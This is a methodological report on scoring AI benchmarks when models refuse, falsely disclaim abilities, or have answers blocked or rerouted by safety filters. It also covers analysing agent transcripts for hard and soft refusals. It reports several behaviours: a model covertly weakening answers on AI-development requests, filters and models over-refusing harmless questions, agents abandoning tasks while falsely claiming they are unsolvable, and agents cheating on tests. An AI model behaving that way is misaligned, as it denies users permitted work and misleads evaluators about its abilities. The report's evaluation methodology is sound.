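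Refusals can also depend on the correct answer. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models as screeners that distinguish toxins from benign proteins, using 100 stand-ins for each. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of the toxins and 37 of the benign proteins, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 71 and 18. Each model's detection and false-alarm rates therefore describe only the proteins it assessed. For Opus 4.8, those were 29 toxins and 82 benign proteins, instead of 100 of each.

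### HealMed's refusals in nine languages

Refusal rates can also vary with the language of the question. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark in nine languages. Physicians and other medical experts checked and revised the translations. The researchers counted explicit refusals by four commercial models on the benchmark's open-ended questions, with 400 replies per language from each model. They counted a reply as a refusal only if the model declined outright and gave no substantive information.

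| Model | Refusals in all languages | Swahili | Zulu | Other seven languages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 3,600 (0.44%) | 6 (1.50%) | 8 (2.00%) | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 3,600 (0.06%) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 1 of 3,600 (0.03%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave 14 of its 16 refusals in Swahili and Zulu, the two languages in which models generally did worst on the benchmark, and none in English. A difference of eight refusals to none is unlikely to be chance, but eight is a small number, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused nothing in either language.

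Chen and colleagues warn against reading the differences solely as differences in capability, such as GPT-4o knowing less medicine in Zulu, because they may also reflect the policies of the companies that provide the models. The refusals are also too rare to affect scores much. If the model in the opening example declined 2 questions instead of 30, its all-question accuracy would be between 58% and 60%, and its attempted accuracy between 59% and 61%, whichever questions it declined. The average accuracy of 14 models on HealMed's multiple-choice and inference questions was 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English. That gap is far too large for refusals at this rate to explain, although GPT-4o was not one of the 14 models and the question types differ.

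### True disclaimers, false disclaimers and disclaimers before an answer

To tell whether a self-disclaimer is true, an evaluator has to compare it with the test conditions. The table gives invented examples.

| Reply | Conditions of the test | Disclaimer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no web access and cannot give today's exchange rate. | The test provides no web access. | True, and the question needs the web | Non-attempt |
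| It has no web access and cannot say when the First World War ended. | The test provides no web access. | True, but the model does not need the web | Non-attempt |
| It is only a language model and cannot multiply 17 by 6. | The model solves similar sums in other runs. | False | Non-attempt |
| It cannot read tables. | The question includes the table as plain text. | False | Non-attempt |
| It is only a language model, but 17 times 6 is 102. | None that matter | Irrelevant | Correct |

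The second row is the easiest to misread. The model's statement about web access is accurate, so an evaluator who checks only whether it is true would record the question as impossible without a browser. In one similar reply from the study of students, ChatGPT said that it had no real-time information on current tax rates in Canada, but it could still have given the latest rates in its training data, with their date. To decide whether a limitation prevented an answer, the evaluator has to consider what the question requires as well as what the model had available.

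Some benchmarks give credit for true disclaimers. Kirichenko and colleagues' grading instructions for AbstentionBench count a reply as appropriate abstention if the model says it is a text-based assistant and cannot handle the kind of input or output requested. That is sensible when the model really cannot fulfil the request, but in the fourth row of the table the same rule would give credit for a false statement.

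Like SimpleQA, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, counts a disclaimer followed by an answer as an attempt. It sorts true refusals into those that cite missing evidence, those that cite safety and those that give no clear reason. Suppose that, in the typical case of the opening example, the model answers after 10 of its 30 disclaimers and gets 6 right. It has then attempted 80 questions and got 48 right, so its accuracy is 48% on all questions and 60% on attempted ones. A keyword search for "only a language model" would miss those ten attempts and lower the all-question accuracy to 42%.

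A model can also lack an ability without disclaiming it, so a low rate of disclaimers doesn't prove that the model can do what the test requires. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined how models in a large collection of real conversations responded when users asked for something beyond the models' abilities. Some refused, and some answered with qualifications. Others steered the user to a different task, pretended to have done what the user asked, or tried without mentioning any limitation. A grader would probably count the last two as attempts and mark most of them wrong.

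### How well models judge their own abilities

False disclaimers are errors of underconfidence, but studies of models' self-knowledge have mostly found overconfidence. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Their decisions about whether to take on a task were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, which led to bad decisions. Except among Anthropic's models, newer and larger models were generally no better at telling likely successes from likely failures.

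Models also have trouble identifying questions they can't answer. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) included a task in which a model had to write a question it could not answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. They could have succeeded by asking what time it was when they wrote the question, which a later run could not know. This is weak evidence for false disclaimers, since a model may write an ordinary quiz question out of habit rather than because it expects to fail.

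Neither study counts how often models falsely deny having an ability during a test. A model that overrates its abilities on average can still give a trained denial whenever a question mentions a table or a website, so evaluators cannot use average overconfidence to rule out false denials.

### Whether to score refusals as failures

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on laboratory procedures, scores a refusal as zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests (7.1%), while Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none. Excluding the refusals would have raised Gemini's average score by a little under 8% in relative terms.

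The case for scoring refusals as failures is that both leave a user who asked a harmless question without an answer. In the study of students, those who received refusals or statements of inability were less likely to return to ChatGPT, though this correlation does not prove that the replies drove them away. Scoring refusals as failures also prevents a model from raising its score by declining hard questions. In the hard case of the example, such refusals make attempted accuracy 13 points too high.

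Leaving refusals out also means comparing models on different questions. In Saban, Bannur and colleagues' *GlobeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26.35% of all tasks and 44.93% of those left after excluding refusals. Nearly all the refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers rank models by the first figure and caution that the second cannot be compared across models.

The argument against scoring refusals as failures is that a refusal and a wrong answer are different evidence about what a model knows. This matters most when an evaluator is testing for a dangerous capability. In the easy case of the example, scoring refusals as failures would put the model at 33%, which might reassure readers even though the model could answer 60% of the questions. A user could get the remaining correct answers by finding a wording that the model did not refuse. Weidener and colleagues'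 results with different system prompts suggest that this would not be hard for some models.

Which score to use depends on the claim. All-question accuracy is the right measure of how useful a model currently is to people, but it gives only a lower limit on the model's forced accuracy. In the example, forced accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 72% in the typical case, 51% to 81% in the hard case and 33% to 63% in the easy case. All three ranges contain the true 60%, but they are too wide to support many conclusions.

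When developers assess dangerous capabilities, they therefore also test versions of their models trained not to refuse. If such a version of the model in the example answered all 100 questions and got about 60 right, the developer would know that the released model scored 33% mostly because it refused questions. The comparison is only approximate, because the extra training can change more than the refusals.

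## Scoring a model whose safety filter blocks or reroutes questions

Unlike a refusal by the model itself, a filter block comes from a separate classifier, so it gives an evaluator no evidence of what the model knows. In *PeerRank · Run “Mondial”* (2026), a small test by a software vendor, the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked high-school biology questions that Fable 5 had written.

Most experience with scoring such a model comes from Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 does not have Fable 5's safety classifiers. Most outside evaluators could only test the underlying model with those classifiers in place.

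### What a blocked question looks like in the records

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns HTTP 200, the standard web code for success. If the block comes before the model has written anything, the reply is empty. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the reply ended, and another usually names a category such as cybersecurity or biology. Testing software that checks only for error codes will record the empty reply as an ordinary answer, which a grader may then mark as wrong.

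Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for these blocks, which makes them easy to confuse with refusals by the model itself. Inspect records them as "content_filter" instead. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a blocked task typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure. Inspect can raise an error for each block, but by default the first error stops the whole test, so an evaluator who wants the remaining results has to change that setting too.

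The filter can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells users to discard the partial text, so an evaluator should not grade it. Because the model has already begun to answer in these cases, *Refusals and fallback* contradicts *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, which reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5.

An evaluator's own instructions can trigger a block on a harmless question. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. A benchmark prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before answering could therefore trigger blocks on questions about any subject, including arithmetic. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises users to change the prompt.

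### How fallback works

An evaluator can avoid empty replies by turning on fallback, which sends a blocked request to another model. At launch, Fable 5's fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, and the usage record lists every attempt.

Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, a programming tool that some evaluators used to run their tests, switched models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each answer.

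Counting blocks can understate how many turns the fallback model answered. After a block, Anthropic sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These turns have no marker of a switch, because the filter did not block them, but the usage record still shows which model replied.

A test that sends many questions at once could get answers to some blocked questions and blanks for others, because the evaluator gets an empty reply if the fallback model has reached its rate limit. If the filter blocks a reply partway through, the fallback model continues from the partial text when the evaluator receives the reply as a stream, but starts without that text when the reply arrives all at once.

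### Three scores from the same run

Suppose a test has *T* tasks and the filter blocks a request in *B* of them. The tested model solves *C* of the other tasks by itself, and *F* of the *B* tasks end in success with the fallback model's help. An evaluator can score the run in three ways:

- Blocked tasks count as failures: *C* / *T*
- Blocked tasks are left out: *C* / (*T* − *B*)
- Fallback answers count: (*C* + *F*) / *T*

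*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, gives enough numbers to calculate all three for Fable 5's successor, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Vals AI used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and they assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted assisted tasks as failures. It therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the fallbacks assisted with only 23 of 267 tasks.

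BridgeBench's rerun of Fable 5 in July 2026 is a smaller and more extreme case. Only 3 of its 12 debugging tasks reportedly reached the model, and the other nine scored zero. The last column of the table shows the possible scores with that split, depending on how many tasks each model would solve.

| Treatment of blocked tasks | SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | BridgeBench debugging, Fable 5 |
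|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% | 0–25% |
| Left out | 41.8% | 86.5% | 0–100% |
| Fallback answers count | 22.9% | 85.0% | 0–100% |

If Fable 5 solved all three of the BridgeBench tasks that reached it, it would score 25% with blocked tasks counted as failures and 100% with them left out. If a fallback model answered the blocked tasks, the score could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how many that model solved.

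Counting blocked tasks as failures measures the product a programmer gets without setting up fallback, while counting fallback answers measures the product with fallback, which is a mixture of two or more models. Both scores fairly describe something Anthropic sells, but a reader could easily mistake the mixture's score for Fable's own.

Leaving out blocked tasks measures Fable alone, but only on the tasks that the filter did not block. On SRE Bench, the success rate was 41.8% on the unassisted tasks and 16.4% on the assisted ones (32 of 195). The assisted tasks may have been harder, the fallback models may have been weaker, or switching models partway through a task may have hurt performance. Running the fallback models alone on the 67 unassisted tasks would help separate these explanations.

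None of the three scores measures what Fable 5.1 could do without a filter. If it still solved the same 28 tasks without one, its SRE Bench score could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That was true for outsiders, but an organisation with access to Mythos 5 could test the underlying model without these classifiers.

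### Fable 5's results in June 2026

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch and counted the answers Opus 4.8 gave on fallback. It recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, mostly on science questions. Anthropic had put fallback at under 5% of sessions on average. The figures are compatible because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of sessions, and the benchmarks may well contain more science than ordinary use does.

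On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the filter rerouted 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8's own score. If Opus 4.8 got about 45% of the rerouted questions right, roughly its rate on the whole test, it contributed about 4 points to Fable 5's score. Counting the rerouted questions as failures would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

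Counting fallback answers also tends to shrink the measured gap between the two models. On the rerouted questions, both scores come from Opus 4.8, so the 7-point overall lead has to come from the other 91% of the test, where the lead would be nearly 8 points.

Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback in June. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) mentions a high refusal rate, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI put the rate at nearly 100% in these two fields and published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

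Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the overall Vals Index with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without, a drop from second place to 94th. Heavy blocking in one subject can therefore have little effect on an average over many benchmarks.

The two GPQA scores also set a minimum for the third, Fable 5's accuracy on the questions that the filter did not block. Opus 4.8 helped to produce the answers that account for the 37.6-point difference, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 therefore got at least 89% of the remaining questions right (55.56/62.38), which means that its 94th place was mostly the result of the filter.

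The near-total blocking did not extend to all security work. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran Fable 5 on 200 security-relevant coding tasks and saw no blocks. Its benchmark tests whether a model can write safe code, which a classifier may rate as less dangerous than finding or exploiting flaws.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that Snorkel AI helps to fund, compared models separately on the tasks Fable 5 completed by itself. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

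| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a switch | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| With a switch to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not given | not given |
| Composite score | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

Comparing the models on the same unswitched tasks is fairer than excluding the blocked tasks from Fable 5's score alone. GPT-5.5's two scores are almost equal, which suggests that the unswitched tasks were about as hard as the full set.

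However, Fable 5's pass rates do not fit a switch in 35% of tasks. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the composite would be about 21%. The composite is 22.0%, which implies a switch in about 15% of tasks, so the figures may come from different sets of tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, did not run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

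### Whether the filter blocked all of ProgramBench

Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5's safety filter blocked all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which asks a model to reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form. According to the article, the filter classified this as a security risk, and Fable 5 scored zero but still topped the ranking.

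A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also gives ProgramBench a fallback rate of 100%, which is some support for the claim that the filter stopped every task, but both the claim and the chart come from secondary accounts. With fallback on, a rate of 100% would mean that Opus 4.8 worked on every task, so any score would include its work.

The claim about first place is more doubtful. A model that scores zero can top a ranking only if every other model also scores zero, or if the ranking includes something else, such as fallback answers. Machine Heart does not explain which applied. Either way, the ranking would not be evidence that Fable 5 could do the tasks.

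### False positives

A safety filter's false positives are the harmless questions it blocks. In June, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, sent Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions. The filter blocked 43 of them (36%), including all the high-school biology questions and 73% of the virology questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. If blocked questions count as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 64% on this test, even if it answered every other question correctly.

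The test is small, but its result agrees with Okonkwo and colleagues' study of biomedical questions, in which other models could answer most of the questions Fable 5 missed. In both, the subject of the questions triggered the filter, not their difficulty.

Within days of the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the company had made its safeguards too stringent and was working to reduce false positives in biological research (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

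Anthropic also changed a safeguard that was harder to detect. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. This is worse for an evaluator than a block, because the evaluator can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary attempt. The programmer Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

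By September, Anthropic was reporting "low volumes of false positives" in biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning, so it now charges for requests in these categories that are blocked before any output. Its help page describes the false positive rates in these categories, which do not include cybersecurity, as its lowest. These descriptions are only relative, so an evaluator cannot use them to correct a score.

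### How the filter changed by Fable 5.1

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it in July with additional safeguards. Mercor reran its benchmarks on the new release, with Opus 4.8 handling blocked prompts. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the score fell by more than 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve debugging from a system's logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%.

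Mercor suggested that the re-released model struggled with diagnosis. But Mercor's score combines that model's answers with Opus 4.8's, so it would also fall if the new safeguards sent more debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. This explanation is plausible because the filter blocked nine debugging tasks in BridgeBench's rerun that month. The two evaluators treated blocks differently, so the same filter change could have caused both Mercor's 10-point drop and BridgeBench's zeros.

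Fable 5.1 was blocked less often on some security work. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested it on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails and remarked that "it does security work now". It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs.

Machine Heart reported that the filter intercepted about 20.9% of cases for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Vals AI reported 8.6% for Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough because the two sources may count blocks differently. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and the filter remained uneven, with a 74% fallback rate on SRE Bench.

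The fallback models also changed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger fallback in Opus 5 because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in those fields. A biology question that Fable 5.1's filter blocks can therefore go to a newer model than it did in June. A higher score with fallback could reflect a looser filter, a better fallback model or a better Fable.

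### What evaluators report

Evaluators do not agree on how to score fallback answers. Artificial Analysis counts them and marks the affected entries "with fallback". Vals AI's September note gives two sets of scores, one that counts fallback answers and one that treats tasks assisted by a fallback as failures. It also states how many tasks the fallbacks assisted with on the two most affected benchmarks. Its list of results uses the higher score for SRE Bench but apparently the lower one, 5.83% instead of 6.67%, for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Readers therefore have to check which rule was used for each benchmark.

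Leaving out even a few blocked tasks can change which model comes first. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks and excluded 26 that Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 led by 92.9 points to 92.0. If Tessl had scored the 26 refusals as zero, Fable 5's average would have fallen to about 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would have led if it averaged more than about 32 points on those tasks. Tessl discloses the exclusion, so readers can make this correction.

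Publishing *T*, *B*, *C* and *F* lets readers calculate all three scores. Inspect makes these counts easier to collect by recording, for each task, which model the evaluator requested, which one replied and how many requests the fallback handled. Evaluators must also report the run date, because Anthropic can retune the filter without changing the model.

Evaluators should also record the fallback model. Anthropic's default setting chooses it by category, and the company does not publish the full routing for each model. An evaluator who specifies the fallback models in advance can at least keep that part of the mixture the same between runs.

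## Reading transcripts to find out why a task was not attempted

In a question-and-answer test, the model gives one reply to each question, and the evaluator can usually recognise a non-attempt by reading that reply. It is harder to tell whether an agent attempted a task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called a scaffold passes each tool's output back to the model and prompts it for the next step. The agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, but the evaluator often checks only the end result, such as whether the agent found a hidden password.

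An agent can refuse at once, or it can work for fifty steps and then stop, declare the task impossible, or ask a user for help when no user is there. A pass-or-fail check records all of these as failures, the same as when an agent tries everything and isn't good enough. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. In a safety test, this can make an agent look better than it is, because an agent that fails at its task may seem safe when it leaks no information (Singapore AISI, 2026).

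To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to read the transcript, which is the full log of a run, including the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes how the institute's researchers did this with 6,390 transcripts, produced by running nine models ten times each on 71 private cybersecurity tasks. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, from novice to expert level, in which the agent has to break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Two developers, anonymised as A and B, released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. Each developer's models are numbered from oldest to newest, so B1 is developer B's oldest model and B5 its newest.

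Each agent worked on an isolated Linux machine with five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for analysing compiled software, and a tool for submitting the flag, which it could use any number of times. An attempt ended only when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). If the model sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold sent a prompt to carry on using its best judgement, so a model that refused at the start could refuse hundreds more times in the same attempt.

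The main score was the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each developer solved 55%, two to four times as many tasks as the models from early 2024. The researchers then checked whether the failures were genuine.

The researchers began by reading a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright or triggered policy warnings from their developer. A1, B2 and B3 often made an initial attempt and then stopped engaging. They claimed the task was impossible, asked for help, told the user what to do, or summarised their progress without calling another tool. The researchers call this an "eventual soft refusal", and they call an outright refusal a "hard" refusal. The term "soft refusal" can mislead, because the behaviour need not come from safety training and the agent may have run out of ideas.

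A model may also have been right to stop. In one transcript, A1 gave up, saying it could not access the program files it was meant to analyse. If those files were missing, the fault was in the test. The evaluator can't tell from A1's message alone, but can find out by checking the machine.

It is hard to judge from a small sample how common a pattern is, so the researchers next counted the messages in every transcript. Most had between 100 and 800, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. But about 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered this sentence in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. If nearly all of those calls came from the transcripts with repeated refusals, B4 made about 280 in each.

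Checking only tool use would have missed B4's refusals. The researchers also measured the share of each model's messages that included a tool call. It was below 75% for B1, B2 and B3 but close to 100% for B4, because a refusal sent through the submission tool counts as a tool call. By this measure, B4 followed the scaffold's instructions better than developer B's other models.

A keyword search confirmed the hard refusals. A stock apology appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy flag appeared in 31% of B5's. The search counted a transcript if the phrase occurred even once, so B5 may not have given up in all of those attempts. The policy flags came from the developer's detection system, so they are closer to filter blocks than to refusals by the model.

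To find soft refusals, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, read the agents' messages one at a time and mark whether each contained a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved with the information provided. On ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained this statement, a request for more information, or instructions to the user. The newest models, A4 and B5, rarely wrote any of these.

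B5's result is less informative than A4's. More than three-quarters of B5's messages had no commentary, and the researchers had told GPT-4.1 to mark an empty message as not containing the statement. They also did not scan the models' hidden reasoning. A rate based on all of B5's messages was therefore unlikely to exceed 25%, however often the model gave up.

Scanning ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would have cost about £2,100, or somewhat less because successful runs were shorter. The researchers spot-checked the labels but did not measure an error rate. They also did not establish whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals, so they say only that B4 might have scored much higher.

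The full study is a better source than the institute's shorter blog post, which reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and that another triggered policy flags in 30%. In the full study, both figures belong to B5. The blog post also omits B4's much higher refusal rate.

### Whether refusals fall on the same tasks

UK AISI's researchers report that B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, but write as if it had not attempted a third of the tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) also describes the result as a refusal of roughly 30% of tasks. The difference matters a great deal because B4 had ten attempts at each task.

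If B4 refused at random, with a 30% chance on each attempt, the probability of it refusing the same task ten times in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. All 71 tasks would almost certainly get at least one genuine attempt, and the average task would get seven. If B4 instead always refused the same 30% of tasks and never refused the others, about 21 tasks would get no genuine attempt, and B4 could solve at most 50 of the 71, or 70%.

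The table shows the effect on the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, assuming all tasks are equally hard for the model.

| Chance of success in a genuine attempt | No refusals | 30% of attempts refused at random | The same 30% of tasks always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 52% | 46% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 70% |

Random refusals hardly matter on tasks the model usually solves, because it needs only a few genuine attempts to succeed. They matter more on tasks it solves only occasionally, which are often the tasks that most interest an evaluator of dangerous capabilities. Refusals concentrated on certain tasks lower the score however capable the model is.

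The case study does not break B4's refusals down by task, but it includes a chart of ten failed attempts, each at a different task that no model solved. In seven of the ten, B4 barely used the command line or Python, which is an indirect sign of refusal. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, the chance of seven or more refusals in ten would be about 1%. This suggests that B4 refused some tasks much more often than others, but it is weak evidence because the ten tasks were not a random sample and B4 may not have refused in all seven attempts.

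*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) supports the same conclusion for small open-weight models. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times each, varying the random seed and how randomly the model chose its words. A judge model labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label all 20 times.

One of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 79% of the time. It got the same label all 20 times on 73% of the requests, so its refusals depended mainly on the request. If every reply had had the same 79% chance of being a refusal, whatever the request, the model would have refused only about 1% of the requests all 20 times, and nearly all the others would have got mixed labels. Its decisions varied more on borderline subjects, especially copyright. For 22% of the requests about hacking, the subject closest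 to the institute's tasks, the most common label appeared fewer than 16 times out of 20. Larsen tested single replies to openly harmful requests, so these percentages may not carry over to agents on security exercises.

Evaluators can count how many of the ten attempts at each task contain genuine work instead of assuming either pattern. They can then report any task with no genuine attempts as untested.

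### The seven-step guide and its refusal scanner

UK AISI's researchers devised their checks as they went along. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a standard procedure based on the experience of several evaluators. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation contributed lessons from finding agents that cheated in its own tests. The steps are:

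1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database.
3. Explore them, by hand and with software.
4. Narrow the question to signals that a scanner can detect.
5. Build the scanner, an automated check that searches transcripts for a pattern.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun tasks that the model refused.

In the guide's worked example, agents scored unexpectedly low on capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had called key steps too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then built a simple scanner to search the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

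The keyword scanner found a few refusals but missed others, because models worded their refusals in many ways, which differed between generations, and some refused without any obvious keyword. The keyword search in the earlier case study worked well on B4 because that model kept repeating one stock sentence.

The researchers therefore had a language model read each transcript and choose one of four labels:

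- **No refusal:** the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- **Partial refusal:** the agent shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- **Indirect refusal:** the agent avoids the task without explicitly refusing.
- **Critical refusal:** the agent refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

The scanner reads the entire transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In the earlier case study, however, GPT-4.1 was more reliable when it read one message at a time. How much text a scanner should read at once depends partly on the question. A single message is enough to identify an apology, but checking whether the agent ever attempted the task requires the whole transcript. For long transcripts, Dubois and colleagues generally recommend scanning smaller pieces, because scanners can miss things in the middle of a long text.

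They also report that in early runs, the scanner sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so the instructions have to state clearly that its job is to grade. Scanner outputs also sometimes describe content that is not in the transcript. Asking for an explanation and the relevant message before the label makes these descriptions easier to check.

A scanner needs the same check against human labels as a grader, and the sample has to include transcripts the scanner did not flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain refusals, and the scanner flags 60 of these and nothing else. An evaluator who checked only the flagged transcripts would find no errors and miss the other 40 refusals. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain refusals, is 100%. Recall, the share of refusals that the scanner flags, is 60%. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 75%.

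Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals and 99.0% accuracy on the four labels, based on 400 transcripts. These figures are better treated as an illustration than as a measure of how well such scanners work. The researcher labelled the validation set without a second annotator. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and credits the result to Sonnet 4 in the next. It also gives the validation set as 25% of the data, but 400 is 32% of the 1,247 transcripts it describes.

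Some agents had abandoned tasks while claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. After seeing the validation results, the researchers changed a definition so that claiming the challenge is unsolvable counts as an indirect refusal. They then checked the revised scanner on the same validation set instead of new transcripts.

The wider definition helps find runs that need attention, but it puts three causes under one label. An agent may avoid a task because of its training, give up because it lacks the skill, or correctly report that the task is broken. After a testing exercise with agents, UK AISI advised evaluators to define their failure categories clearly and without overlaps. An evaluator who uses the guide's scanner should then sort the indirect refusals by cause.

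Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, including tools that fail, and compared their results with human labels on transcripts not used for development. Performance varied substantially between benchmarks, flaws and models. The scanners still found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human reviewers would have been unlikely to find by reading randomly chosen transcripts.

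An evaluator can calculate how many transcripts to check before concluding that a problem is rare. Suppose a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a human reader notices it 80% of the time. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of revealing the fault, so the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is 0.96ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 75 transcripts. A scanner that detects only half the faults would need to check about 120. The calculation assumes that transcripts are independent. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent, since a missing file would affect all of them, so the sample should cover as many tasks as possible.

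### Signs of missing tools and signs of trained behaviour

Dubois and colleagues distinguish between signals from the test environment and signals from the agent. Environmental signals include "command not found" and "module not found" errors, connection timeouts, denied permissions and garbled or truncated tool outputs. Signals from the agent include signs of refusal, which can be direct statements such as "I cannot" or indirect behaviour such as changing the subject or working on something irrelevant.

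The guide provides a scanner that searches tool outputs for "command not found" and lists each missing command, such as the network-scanning tool nmap. It only matches a text pattern, so it needs no language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests that an evaluator might respond to such a result by installing the missing tools. The institute and Meridian Labs built the Inspect Scout software to run these scanners.

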